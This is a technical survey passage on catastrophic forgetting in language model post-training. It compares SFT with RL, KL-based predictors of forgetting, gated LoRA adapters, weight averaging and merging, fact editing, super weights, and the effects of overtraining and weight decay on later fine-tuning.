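| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

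Models learned more from SFT than from GRPO only on instruction following and, slightly, on MMLU with Qwen. In a separate test of SFT on the model's own answers, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data.

These results may seem to conflict with InstructGPT, where RL itself caused the losses. One possible reason for the difference is the type of reward. Many different solutions can pass a check on the final answer, so the model can keep most of its existing behaviour, while a reward based on human preferences may favour a new style on every prompt.

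### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what drives forgetting using a network small enough to train about 500 times with each method. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, using 500 images for each task. In the digit task, any label of the right parity was correct, so it could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

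One version of SFT taught the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. RL rewarded any label of the right parity, and the network forgot clothing more slowly. Across the runs, these measures of change predicted forgetting to different degrees (an R² of 1 would be perfect prediction):

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned model first | 0.93 |
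| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (its strength in its strongest direction) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the changes in output on digits only, so they could predict forgetting without any clothing images. Weight distance predicted forgetting much less accurately, even when parameters that mattered for clothing counted more. The direction of the KL divergence made little difference.

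The toy network may exaggerate how well KL predicts forgetting. Both tasks use the same ten outputs, so training that makes the label 0 more likely for digits can easily make it more likely for clothing too. A language model's tasks overlap less neatly, which may be one reason the fit was looser there.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the SFT labels. For each image, they calculated the distribution of correct labels closest to the base network's output, and trained on labels drawn from it. Networks trained this way forgot even less than those trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The answers a model learns from therefore seem to matter more than whether it is trained with SFT or RL.

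### Why on-policy training stays close to the starting model

Suppose the network is given a picture of a 4 and assigns each of the five even labels a probability of 12%, or 60% in total. If training raises each of them to 20%, the network is always right, and the KL divergence of the tuned network from the base is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. If SFT instead teaches it to answer 0 every time, it is also always right, but the divergence is ln(1/0.12), or 2.12 nats.

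The same holds for any question with a right-or-wrong reward. If the model is right with probability p, keeping only its correct answers, in their original proportions, gives a divergence of −ln p from the original model. No distribution that is always right is closer to the original. RL moves the model in this direction because it samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones roughly as often as they occur. SFT on answers from another source doesn't tend to do this.

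Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest solution under certain conditions. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the proof gives good reason to expect this tendency in a language model but doesn't guarantee it.

RL differs from SFT in training on the model's own answers (on-policy data) and in learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on chemistry. An RL method that learned only from the model's correct answers forgot roughly as little as GRPO. SimPO, which learned from both good and bad answers written by other models, behaved like SFT. RL's advantage therefore came from on-policy data.

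Slightly stale data can still limit forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* found that when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass, it learned as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot little. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training caused severe forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

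RL can still cause forgetting when the new task is far from what the model already does. *Retaining by Doing* simulates this with one bell curve for the answers to old tasks and another for the answers to a new one. If the model already has a separate curve near the new target, RL can move that curve and leave the old one alone. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar setup, the pressure on the old curve becomes exponentially small as the two curves move apart. But in the simulation, the model began to forget as the new target moved further from its second curve. If the model had only one curve, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT because it had to move the curve that represented the model's old knowledge.

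### Where the KL relation weakens

The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting in *Retaining by Doing* is only 0.52, in large part because it pools tasks with very different KL values. After SFT, the divergence was between 3 and 61 on IFEval and MMLU, but between 797 and 1,255 on Countdown, without a matching increase in forgetting. When calculated separately for each task from the published figures, the correlation is 0.90 for MMLU, 0.90 for Countdown and 0.75 for IFEval. The pooled correlation is therefore a weaker challenge to Shenfeld and colleagues than it first appears.

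Each of these figures rests on only six models, and much of the relation comes from the GRPO models, which diverged little and forgot little. Among the SFT models, forgetting did not always increase with divergence. When Llama-3.2-1B learned MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a divergence of 39, but only 28.9 points at a divergence of 48. KL seems to separate RL from SFT on a given task, but its values can't be compared across tasks.

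In a clearer exception, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that an RL model kept more of its old ability than an SFT model did, despite a larger KL divergence. The proposed explanation is that RL changed the outputs but preserved more of the attention heads the old task depended on.

The underlying problem is that KL divergence on a new task doesn't directly measure what happens on an old one. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound based on the old task instead:

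|change in average reward| ≤ B√(HD/2).

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old model's answers to the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of 100 tokens and a D of 0.0002, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. A KL penalty on new prompts gives this protection only if the new data are similar enough to the old data. OpenAI's method for InstructGPT avoids this problem by training directly on old data, but a company adapting someone else's model usually doesn't have access to it.

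### Losses that standard tests miss

A model can keep its score on a knowledge test and still become worse in other ways. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) used 28 benchmarks to measure these changes in seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 80 billion parameters after further training on legal or medical data. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on instruction following, but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages.

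These are some average changes after SFT on legal data, relative to each model's original score:

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Covering the relevant points | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length and detail of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Multilingual accuracy fell by up to 29.4% in Llama models, and Gemma models' compliance with underspecified requests fell by 54.9%. The seven models' scores on a set of legal tasks changed by between −0.7% and +9.6%, so some models had large losses elsewhere for very little gain on these tasks.

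Thede and colleagues point out that some of these changes aren't harmful. A law firm might want shorter answers, but it would have less reason to want worse multilingual accuracy. All seven models had been post-trained before the study, so some of the abilities they lost may have come from post-training rather than pretraining.

DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT. In a comparison with matched training conditions, DPO lowered scores by 2.7% on average and SFT by 12.7%. On-policy data can't explain the difference, because DPO used pairs of answers prepared in advance. A likelier reason is that DPO, unlike SimPO, has a built-in constraint that pulls the model towards its starting version.

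When Thede and colleagues also removed the general data from the legal training mixture, some abilities got worse and others improved. This is less encouraging than OpenAI's result with pretraining data. But the mixture's general examples may not have covered the abilities at risk, since the developers of these models don't publish most of their training data.

### Keeping the adapter away from old tasks

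Thede and colleagues found that LoRA adapters of higher rank learned more about law and forgot more of everything else. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ had the same effect at ranks 8, 16 and 32. They conclude that tuning these settings can't increase learning without also increasing forgetting. However, both learning rates are very low for LoRA, so the adapters that forgot least may have been undertrained.

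Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Local Support Learning*, argue that the trade-off is avoidable. They trace it to the way a gradient step changes a weight matrix. After one step of size η on a new input x, the layer's output for an old input x_old changes by

−ηg(x · x_old),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The change is zero only if the two inputs are perpendicular (or g is zero). If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.1, the old output moves a tenth as far as the new one, and these shifts can add up over thousands of steps.

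The method trains an ordinary LoRA adapter and adds a gate to each adapted matrix. The gate turns the adapter on only for activations that resemble those from the new task. It uses two statistical models, one fitted to activations from the new task and the other to activations from about a million tokens of general text. If an activation is more likely under the first model, the adapter runs. The method also smooths the gate's decisions over successive tokens.

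Ben-Kish and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, cybersecurity and translation into Igbo, then tested its maths, programming and instruction following. With the adapter always on, the model kept 76.6% of its original performance. The gates raised this to 96.6%, and smoothing raised it to 98.8%. The model still learned the new tasks about as well as with ordinary LoRA. Changing the learning rate, rank or batch size hardly affected forgetting with the gates, whereas ordinary LoRA showed the usual trade-off between learning and forgetting.

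The pretrained weights were frozen in both cases, yet the model still lost almost a quarter of its performance with the ordinary adapter, so freezing gives little protection. Biderman and colleagues also saw forgetting under LoRA. Turning the adapter off protected the old abilities, much as Meta's image layers in Llama 3.2 add nothing when there is no image. The presence of an image is an unmistakable signal, whereas these gates have to infer the task from the activations.

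The result is limited evidence against the trade-off because the new tasks were easy to distinguish from the old ones. A gate can't help as much when a single request needs both, such as a maths problem in Igbo. When old and new inputs overlap, the method deliberately lets the adapter run. Developers also can't merge the adapter into the weights, so running the model takes more computation with each new stage of training. For the main comparison, Ben-Kish and colleagues chose LoRA's settings for performance on the new task alone, which probably caused more forgetting than a careful developer would accept.

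They also tested OP-LoRA, a variant that keeps the update away from the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. It caused about as much forgetting as plain LoRA. An ordinary adapter trained on chemistry already had no more than about 1.7% of its energy (its squared size) in those directions, so OP-LoRA had little to remove. Forgetting therefore seems only weakly tied to the strongest directions, although the measurement covers just one dataset. This result also weakens one possible explanation of why RL causes less forgetting than SFT, which is that RL mostly avoids those directions, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found. The SFT adapter mostly avoided them too and still caused forgetting.

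### Lost or suppressed

A lower score can mean that a model has lost an ability or that it has stopped using it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate in a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on 10,000 number puzzles from Countdown. The model had probably learned to answer everything as if it were a puzzle, since the puzzles seem unlikely to have erased its ability to hold a conversation.

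Further training can bring back a suppressed ability. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO after SFT, Llama's drop in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of relevant points rose above the original level. They caution that such recoveries could be superficial, for example if the model merely pads its answers.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. When a model began learning a second task, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The paper concludes from a recovery test that the knowledge had not disappeared. A model should score near 100% on this test if it still has the knowledge and near zero if it doesn't.

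A model can even regain old facts without retraining on them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe cases in which recall collapses, recovers while the model trains only on new facts, and then declines permanently. They attribute the collapse to a shift of all the old facts' internal representations in the same direction, which prevents the model from recalling the facts but preserves the relations between them. The shift later reverses, but smaller changes to the representations of individual facts keep accumulating and cause the permanent loss.

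The length of training also mattered in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), which used an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning had suppressed some of the rules, the network relearned most of them much faster than a new network could learn them, but this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression.

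Relearning speed is therefore an imperfect test of whether an ability was lost. A network can relearn slowly because the ability was strongly suppressed, or quickly because related knowledge survived, even if the ability was lost. A fairer comparison would use a network that had learned the rest of the grammar but never the missing rules.

This ambiguity doesn't arise with a separate adapter on frozen weights. The adapter can only suppress the original abilities, because a developer can always unload it to restore them.

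## Editing, averaging and pruning weights directly

A developer can partly undo a stage of training by averaging the weights from before and after it. This often keeps most of the new skill and restores most of the old ones. Averaging, merging, pruning and editing all change weights directly, so they also test how fragile the pretrained weights are. Models can do well after losing a random 90% of a weight update, but deleting a single pretrained weight can leave a model unable to write a meaningful sentence.

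### Going part of the way back

Let θ₀ be a model's weights before a stage of training and θ₁ its weights afterwards. Interpolation gives

θ(a) = θ₀ + a(θ₁ − θ₀),

so a = 0 is the old model, a = 1 is the new one and a = 0.5 is their average. With LoRA, this just means scaling the adapter by a. If the loss of old skills is an unavoidable price of the new one, the two should change in step as a rises. If they don't, some value of a between 0 and 1 may keep most of both.

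Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and also tested it on five altered versions of that task, such as recognising objects in sketches:

| a | ImageNet | Average of the five altered tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
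| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

The average of the two models beat each of them on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues also tried to limit how far the weights moved during training, using lower learning rates and a penalty on the distance from the original weights, but neither method matched the best interpolated models.

When two models share a starting point, performance often stays high along the straight line between their weights, including at the midpoint, which is their average. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. The average of two networks trained from different random starting points does no better than an untrained network, partly because their hidden units are in different orders, so averaging mixes unrelated units.

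Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, give a full curve for a language model. They trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-14B on biology tasks, many of which involve DNA, RNA or protein sequences, then scaled it. The general score averages five tests, one of which is IFEval:

| a | Biology | General average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 83.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.4 | 19.1 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
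| 0.6 | 27.4 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| 0.8 | 31.2 | 78.0 | 63.8 |
| 1 | 32.1 | 73.6 | 44.0 |

At a = 0.6, the model had 82% of the gain in biology but only 11% of the loss in general performance. Raising a from 0.8 to 1 added less than a point in biology and lowered the IFEval score by almost 20 points. Much of the forgetting therefore came from raising a further than the new task required.

The general average can mislead because IFEval accounts for 87% of the total loss across the five tests. Other abilities could have different curves, and losses like the multilingual ones that Thede and colleagues found might not show up in this average. As in their study, the model had already been post-trained, so some of the lost skills may not have come from pretraining.

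Interpolation also didn't give the best result in this study. An adapter trained on an equal mixture of biology and general data scored 34.5 in biology and 78.5 on the general tests, slightly better on both than the scaled adapter at a = 0.8. Wang and colleagues did better still by combining a frozen Qwen3-14B with a separate 8-billion-parameter biology model, using a small network to set each model's share of the output probabilities for every token. This scored 42.9 in biology and 83.6 on the general tests, but it requires running both models. When the biology model's share was fixed at 70%, the scores fell to 29.7 and 44.3.

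Averaging can also restore variety in a model's answers. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained small Gemma and Qwen models on maths with SFT for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Averaging the final weights with those from the end of the first epoch gave a higher pass@1 than the final model and a higher pass@k than the early one. RL also needed less data to improve the averaged model than to improve the final checkpoint or an earlier one. Raising the sampling temperature also added variety, but it lowered pass@1.

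This shows that a model can have the accuracy of long training without its loss of variety. It doesn't prove that the final model still had the lost solutions in some hidden form, because half of every weight in the average came from the early checkpoint.

The best ratio can differ between parts of a model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that averaging outperformed a wide range of other methods for limiting what models lose during RL on human preferences, and recommends using different ratios for different parts. *GRIP* (2026) combines a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one, using a reward for short, correct answers to learn a separate ratio for each module. It finds that no single ratio can replace these separate ones. Developers can also average repeatedly during training, as in *Forget About It* (2025), though in some of its cases rehearsing old data worked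 at least as well.

### Merging two trained models

Merging combines models that different runs trained from the same starting weights. If δ_A and δ_B are their weight updates, the simplest merge is the average:

θ_merged = θ₀ + ½(δ_A + δ_B).

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, merged public models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Three of them, here called A, B and C, had been through RL, and two others through SFT. These are the accuracies before and after averaging:

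| Pair | GSM8K, separate models | GSM8K, merged | MATH, separate models | MATH, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL: A and B | 87.3%, 90.8% | 82.4% | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% |
| RL: A and C | 87.3%, 84.2% | 83.0% | 72.5%, 77.6% | 63.3% |
| RL: B and C | 90.8%, 84.2% | 78.4% | 80.1%, 77.6% | 60.8% |
| SFT | 86.8%, 86.2% | 94.2% | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% |

The starting model scored 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH, so every merged RL model was worse than the model before RL. The SFT merge was better than both of the models it combined.

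Wu and colleagues attribute the damage from averaging RL-trained models to the sparsity of RL's updates. In their account, each run finds its own narrow shortcut through weight space, and the updates from different runs are nearly perpendicular, so averaging two models damages both. SFT models, by contrast, end up in a broad region where their averages also work.

The two sets of changes must interact badly inside the network, because perpendicular updates don't explain the failure by themselves. If a model's outputs changed in proportion to its weights, each update would keep half its effect, and the merged model would usually be somewhat better than the starting one. Moving too far from the starting model can't be the cause either. The average of two perpendicular updates of equal length is only 71% as long as each update, so the merged model is closer to the starting model than either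 of the models that were averaged.

The results for individual pairs also don't fit the name "sparsity curse" well. Model C had the least sparse update, with 46.5% of its weights unchanged, compared with 85.7% for A and 76.7% for B. Merging B with C did the most damage, and these two also had the most changed weights in common. Sparser updates may therefore make RL models easier to merge, but three pairs are only weak evidence.

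Some of the measurements also look unreliable. In the tests on 1.5-billion-parameter models, an RL-trained coding model scored 4.8% on GSM8K and 57.3% on MATH, even though MATH is much harder. The scoring probably missed many correct answers because of their format. Two different RL merges also have the same pair of scores, 55.64% and 47.34%, which could be a copying error. Averaging two SFT models of that size gave a MATH score below the mean of their separate scores, so the advantage of SFT was not consistent. The large drops at 7 billion parameters may be real, but it is worth checking how much of them comes from answer formats.

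Wu and colleagues propose a different merge, SAR-Merging. Where two updates push a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the update from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. For models A and B, 5.6% of the weights had such conflicts. SAR-Merging scored 86.6% on GSM8K and 70.8% on MATH, compared with 82.9% and 63.5% without the sensitivity rule. Changing how the merge handled a small share of the weights therefore made a 7-point difference on MATH. Even so, SAR-Merging only returned the model to about its level before RL.

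Combining different skills was harder. A maths model scored 32.9% on HumanEval and a coding model scored 36.6%, but averaging their weights produced a model that scored 15.2%, although only 1.9% of the weights had conflicting updates. SAR-Merging raised the combined model's score to 30.9%.

These failures are a problem for a general argument in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which claims that any average of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model will have a loss at most slightly above the worse one's, because both come from the same base. Wu and colleagues' RL models also shared a starting point, but their averages scored well below both parents on MATH. A shared origin makes averaging possible but evidently doesn't guarantee that it works.

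### Discarding most of an update

DARE, a method from 2023, randomly sets each entry of a weight update to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected value of every entry the same. The DARE paper reported that SFT models could often lose 90% or more of their updates with little effect on performance, which suggests that not every entry is needed to preserve what the model learned.

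Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on their merges of 7-billion-parameter models, comparing plain averaging with averaging after DARE had discarded 90% of each update. Across the four pairs, discarding raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 2.0 points and changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.6 and +0.4 points. The merged model from the SFT pair kept its full advantage over its parents on GSM8K. The result is less informative for the RL pairs because averaging alone had already eliminated the gains.

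The tolerance is striking because, at p = 0.9, the error DARE adds is typically three times as large as the update. But the errors are random, so they mostly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of terms. Suppose an update changes 4,096 terms of a sum by the same small amount c. After DARE, the total change is still 4,096c on average, with a typical error of 3 × √4096 × c = 192c, or about 5%. If the original changes had random signs, their total would be only about 64c, and the error would be three times as large. A model that tolerates DARE has therefore probably learned through many small changes that work together. The error also grows in proportion to the update, so a model with a very large update should tolerate DARE less well.

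BitDelta (2024) stores only the sign of each entry in the update, plus one size for the whole matrix. It reported little loss in performance. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this cuts the update from 16 GB to about 1 GB. If the entries follow a bell curve, the compressed update retains 64% of the original's squared length. Zhu, Alur and Kang's adapters are far smaller still, but they were trained to imitate larger adapters rather than made by deleting numbers from a finished update.

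In all these cases, most of the exact values in the update were unnecessary. The pretrained weights stayed in place, so the results don't show that a model could do without 90% of them.

### Rewriting a single fact

Fact editing tries to change one piece of knowledge and leave everything else alone. ROME, a method from 2022, treats the second matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The input to the matrix is a key k, which might represent the Eiffel Tower, and the output Wk is a value that carries facts about it. To make a model place the tower in Rome, ROME takes these steps:

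1. Run the model on several texts that mention the tower, and average the keys at the last token of its name. Call the result k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces Wk*.
3. Collect keys from a large sample of ordinary text and compute C, the average of kkᵀ, which records the directions that ordinary keys use most.
4. Replace W with

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

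Multiplying W' by k* gives exactly v*, so the new fact is in place. For any other key k, the output moves by (v* − Wk*) times

s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The C⁻¹ terms keep s small for the directions most common in ordinary text, but s is rarely exactly zero. Each edit has rank 1. MEMIT, a later method, inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

Side effects add up when a developer makes one edit after another. Suppose each edit moves an unrelated output by 1% of its length. If the directions are random, 10,000 edits move it by √10,000 × 1%, or its full length. If they all point the same way, 100 edits are enough. Over long sequences of edits, researchers have seen general abilities and earlier edits decline gradually, then collapse suddenly. Occasionally, a single edit has ruined a model.

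AlphaEdit, which its developers presented in 2025, limits the interference by changing the direction of each edit. It multiplies the update Δ by a projection P that removes the directions used by keys the model should preserve. For those keys Pk = 0, so

(W + ΔP)k = Wk

and the old output doesn't move. Ordinary keys use nearly every direction at least slightly, so in practice the method protects only the strongest ones, and later edits have to share the directions that are left. Other recent methods limit how much the edited matrices can grow. These approaches allow many more edits before the model degrades, though none of them makes the remaining space unlimited.

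### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight could raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of the same research, Llama-7B has one such weight, in an early MLP. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than that one, did only slight damage.

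Deleting a weight w that receives an input x changes the output by wx, so deleting a moderate weight can have a very large effect if x is huge, as it is for the super weight. The super weight produces a very large activation that the residual stream carries through the remaining layers, which normally makes common words such as "the" less likely. Without this activation, their probabilities jump and the model stops producing meaningful text.

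Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test by setting Yu and colleagues' super weights to zero. ARC-Easy is a set of four-option science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
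| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

In five other models, removing the two largest weights from the same kind of matrix had almost no effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights aren't universal, which goes too far. They chose the weights by size, while Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the activations, so the search by size may have missed super weights in these models.

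Models can also lose many ordinary weights. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work that removed the smallest 30% to 50% of weights without needing to retrain the model. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* introduced Wanda, which chooses which weights to remove by both their size and the activations they multiply. This should protect super weights better than ranking by size alone. Importance can also be concentrated in larger units. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are pivotal to their models.

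Subramanian and colleagues then trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy while updating only selected weights:

| Weights trained | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Largest | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Random, same kind of matrix | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA, same kind of matrix | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

They call the 4,096 largest weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues had identified only two super weights in this model, so the result is about training only large weights. It fits Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' finding that training only the principal weights worked worst in RL, although the damage here was far greater.

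The run that trained randomly chosen weights used the same learning rate and number of updates, so any weight in either run could typically have moved by at most about 0.04. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter as well as the size of the change. But the random result comes from one run, and a much lower learning rate might have made it safe to train the large weights.

The adapters had no equally critical entries. Subramanian and colleagues found the 1,000 largest entries in a LoRA update, then trained again with those positions frozen. OLMo-1B's accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary LoRA. The second run could compensate by changing other positions, so this is a gentler test than deleting the entries.

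Total distance is a poor guide to the damage from changing pretrained weights, because the damage also depends on which weights change and in what direction. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, so deleting its two super weights moves the model by at most 1.2, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Changing each of its 1.28 billion weights by 0.0001 would move it by 3.6, about three times as far, yet training can make changes of that size without harm. Direction matters too, since the merged RL models probably stayed closer to their starting point than their parents did and still performed worse.

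## When the pretrained weights themselves hinder later learning

If pretraining leaves the weights in a state that is hard to improve or easy to damage, full fine-tuning starts with the same problem as an adapter. Several studies report signs of this. In some, models that had pretrained for longer or reached a lower loss ended up worse after further training. Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than current ones.

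### Ossification

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared models that learned Python from scratch with models that had first learned from English text. They expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data: how much extra Python would a model trained from scratch need to reach the same loss? For small Python datasets, the answer fitted a simple formula:

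D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the amount of extra Python that would have helped as much as pretraining did, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. Both amounts are in characters. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or nearly 500 times the fine-tuning data. The paper's own figure, taken from its graph, is about 1,000 times. With 100 times as much fine-tuning data, the ratio given by the formula falls to about 11.

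With the largest datasets, models with about a million parameters did worse if they had first been pretrained on English than if they had trained only on Python. The pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needs to come within 1% of its best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, because the weights seemed to have hardened and no longer adapted well.

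They used training settings chosen for learning English from scratch and tried few alternatives, so better tuning might have closed the gap. They also warn that large models may behave differently.

Post-training datasets are far too small for ossification to arise. A common rule is to pretrain on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about 140 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. Biderman and colleagues' instruction data for code had 73 million tokens, or 0.05% of that, and their continued pretraining used 20 billion, or a seventh. Ossification is mainly a concern for developers who have enough new text to pretrain a model from scratch.

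### Catastrophic overtraining

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues) found in more than 4,800 experiments on image models that improvements in pretraining accuracy eventually stopped helping on later tasks. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect in language models, called catastrophic overtraining, where extra pretraining made the final model worse.

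Researchers took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to each one with 180,000 example answers, choosing the best of seven learning rates for each checkpoint. Before SFT, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After SFT, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it did no better than the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, so the second half of pretraining brought no lasting benefit on these tests.

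After being trained to handle images, the checkpoints with longer pretraining scored no lower on image tasks than those with shorter pretraining. But they lost more of their text abilities, and they ended with a lower score on one test of common sense.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had also trained at lower rates. That alone might make their weights easier to disturb. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run.

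Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had pretrained for longer, measured by how well they predicted web text. Fine-tuning at a given learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining, even though it moved the weights about the same distance. Up to a point, the better starting model that came from longer pretraining made up for this damage. Beyond that point, more pretraining made the final model worse.

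A simplified network shows how this can happen. It consists of two d × d weight matrices whose product has to match a target matrix, and it learns the target's directions one at a time, strongest first. Learning a direction of strength σ removes an error of σ², but also gives later noise another direction to disturb. If the noise has variance γ² in every weight, the total error after adding it changes by at least

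(2dγ² − σ)σ.

Suppose 2dγ² = 1. Learning a direction of strength 3 can lower the error by up to 6, while learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. Late in pretraining, only weak directions are left to learn, so further training raises the noisy network's error.

In the small models, overtraining mostly increased forgetting. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the new task, very long pretraining eventually worsened predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, but worsened performance on the new task for only two. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage, though the model sometimes then learned less of the new task.

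The decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per weight. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per weight. If the decline depends on this ratio, a model of that size would reach the same point at around 14 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion, so the effect could matter for small models already in use, but Springer and colleagues didn't test a model trained on that many tokens. They also left RL for future work. RL usually changes the weights less than SFT does, so it may cause less damage.

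### Worse base models that fine-tune better

Other pretraining choices can matter as much as its length. One of them is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in addition to the usual update:

θ ← θ − ηλθ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ at its usual value of 0.1, decay shrinks each weight by 0.003% per step.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values of λ, then gave them SFT on twelve tasks. These are the best values they found, with the last column based on six reasoning tasks:

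| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row includes the clearest case of a worse base model doing better after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss rose from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1.0, where perplexity was about 10% higher than at λ = 0.1. Yet both models with stronger decay did noticeably better on reasoning after SFT.

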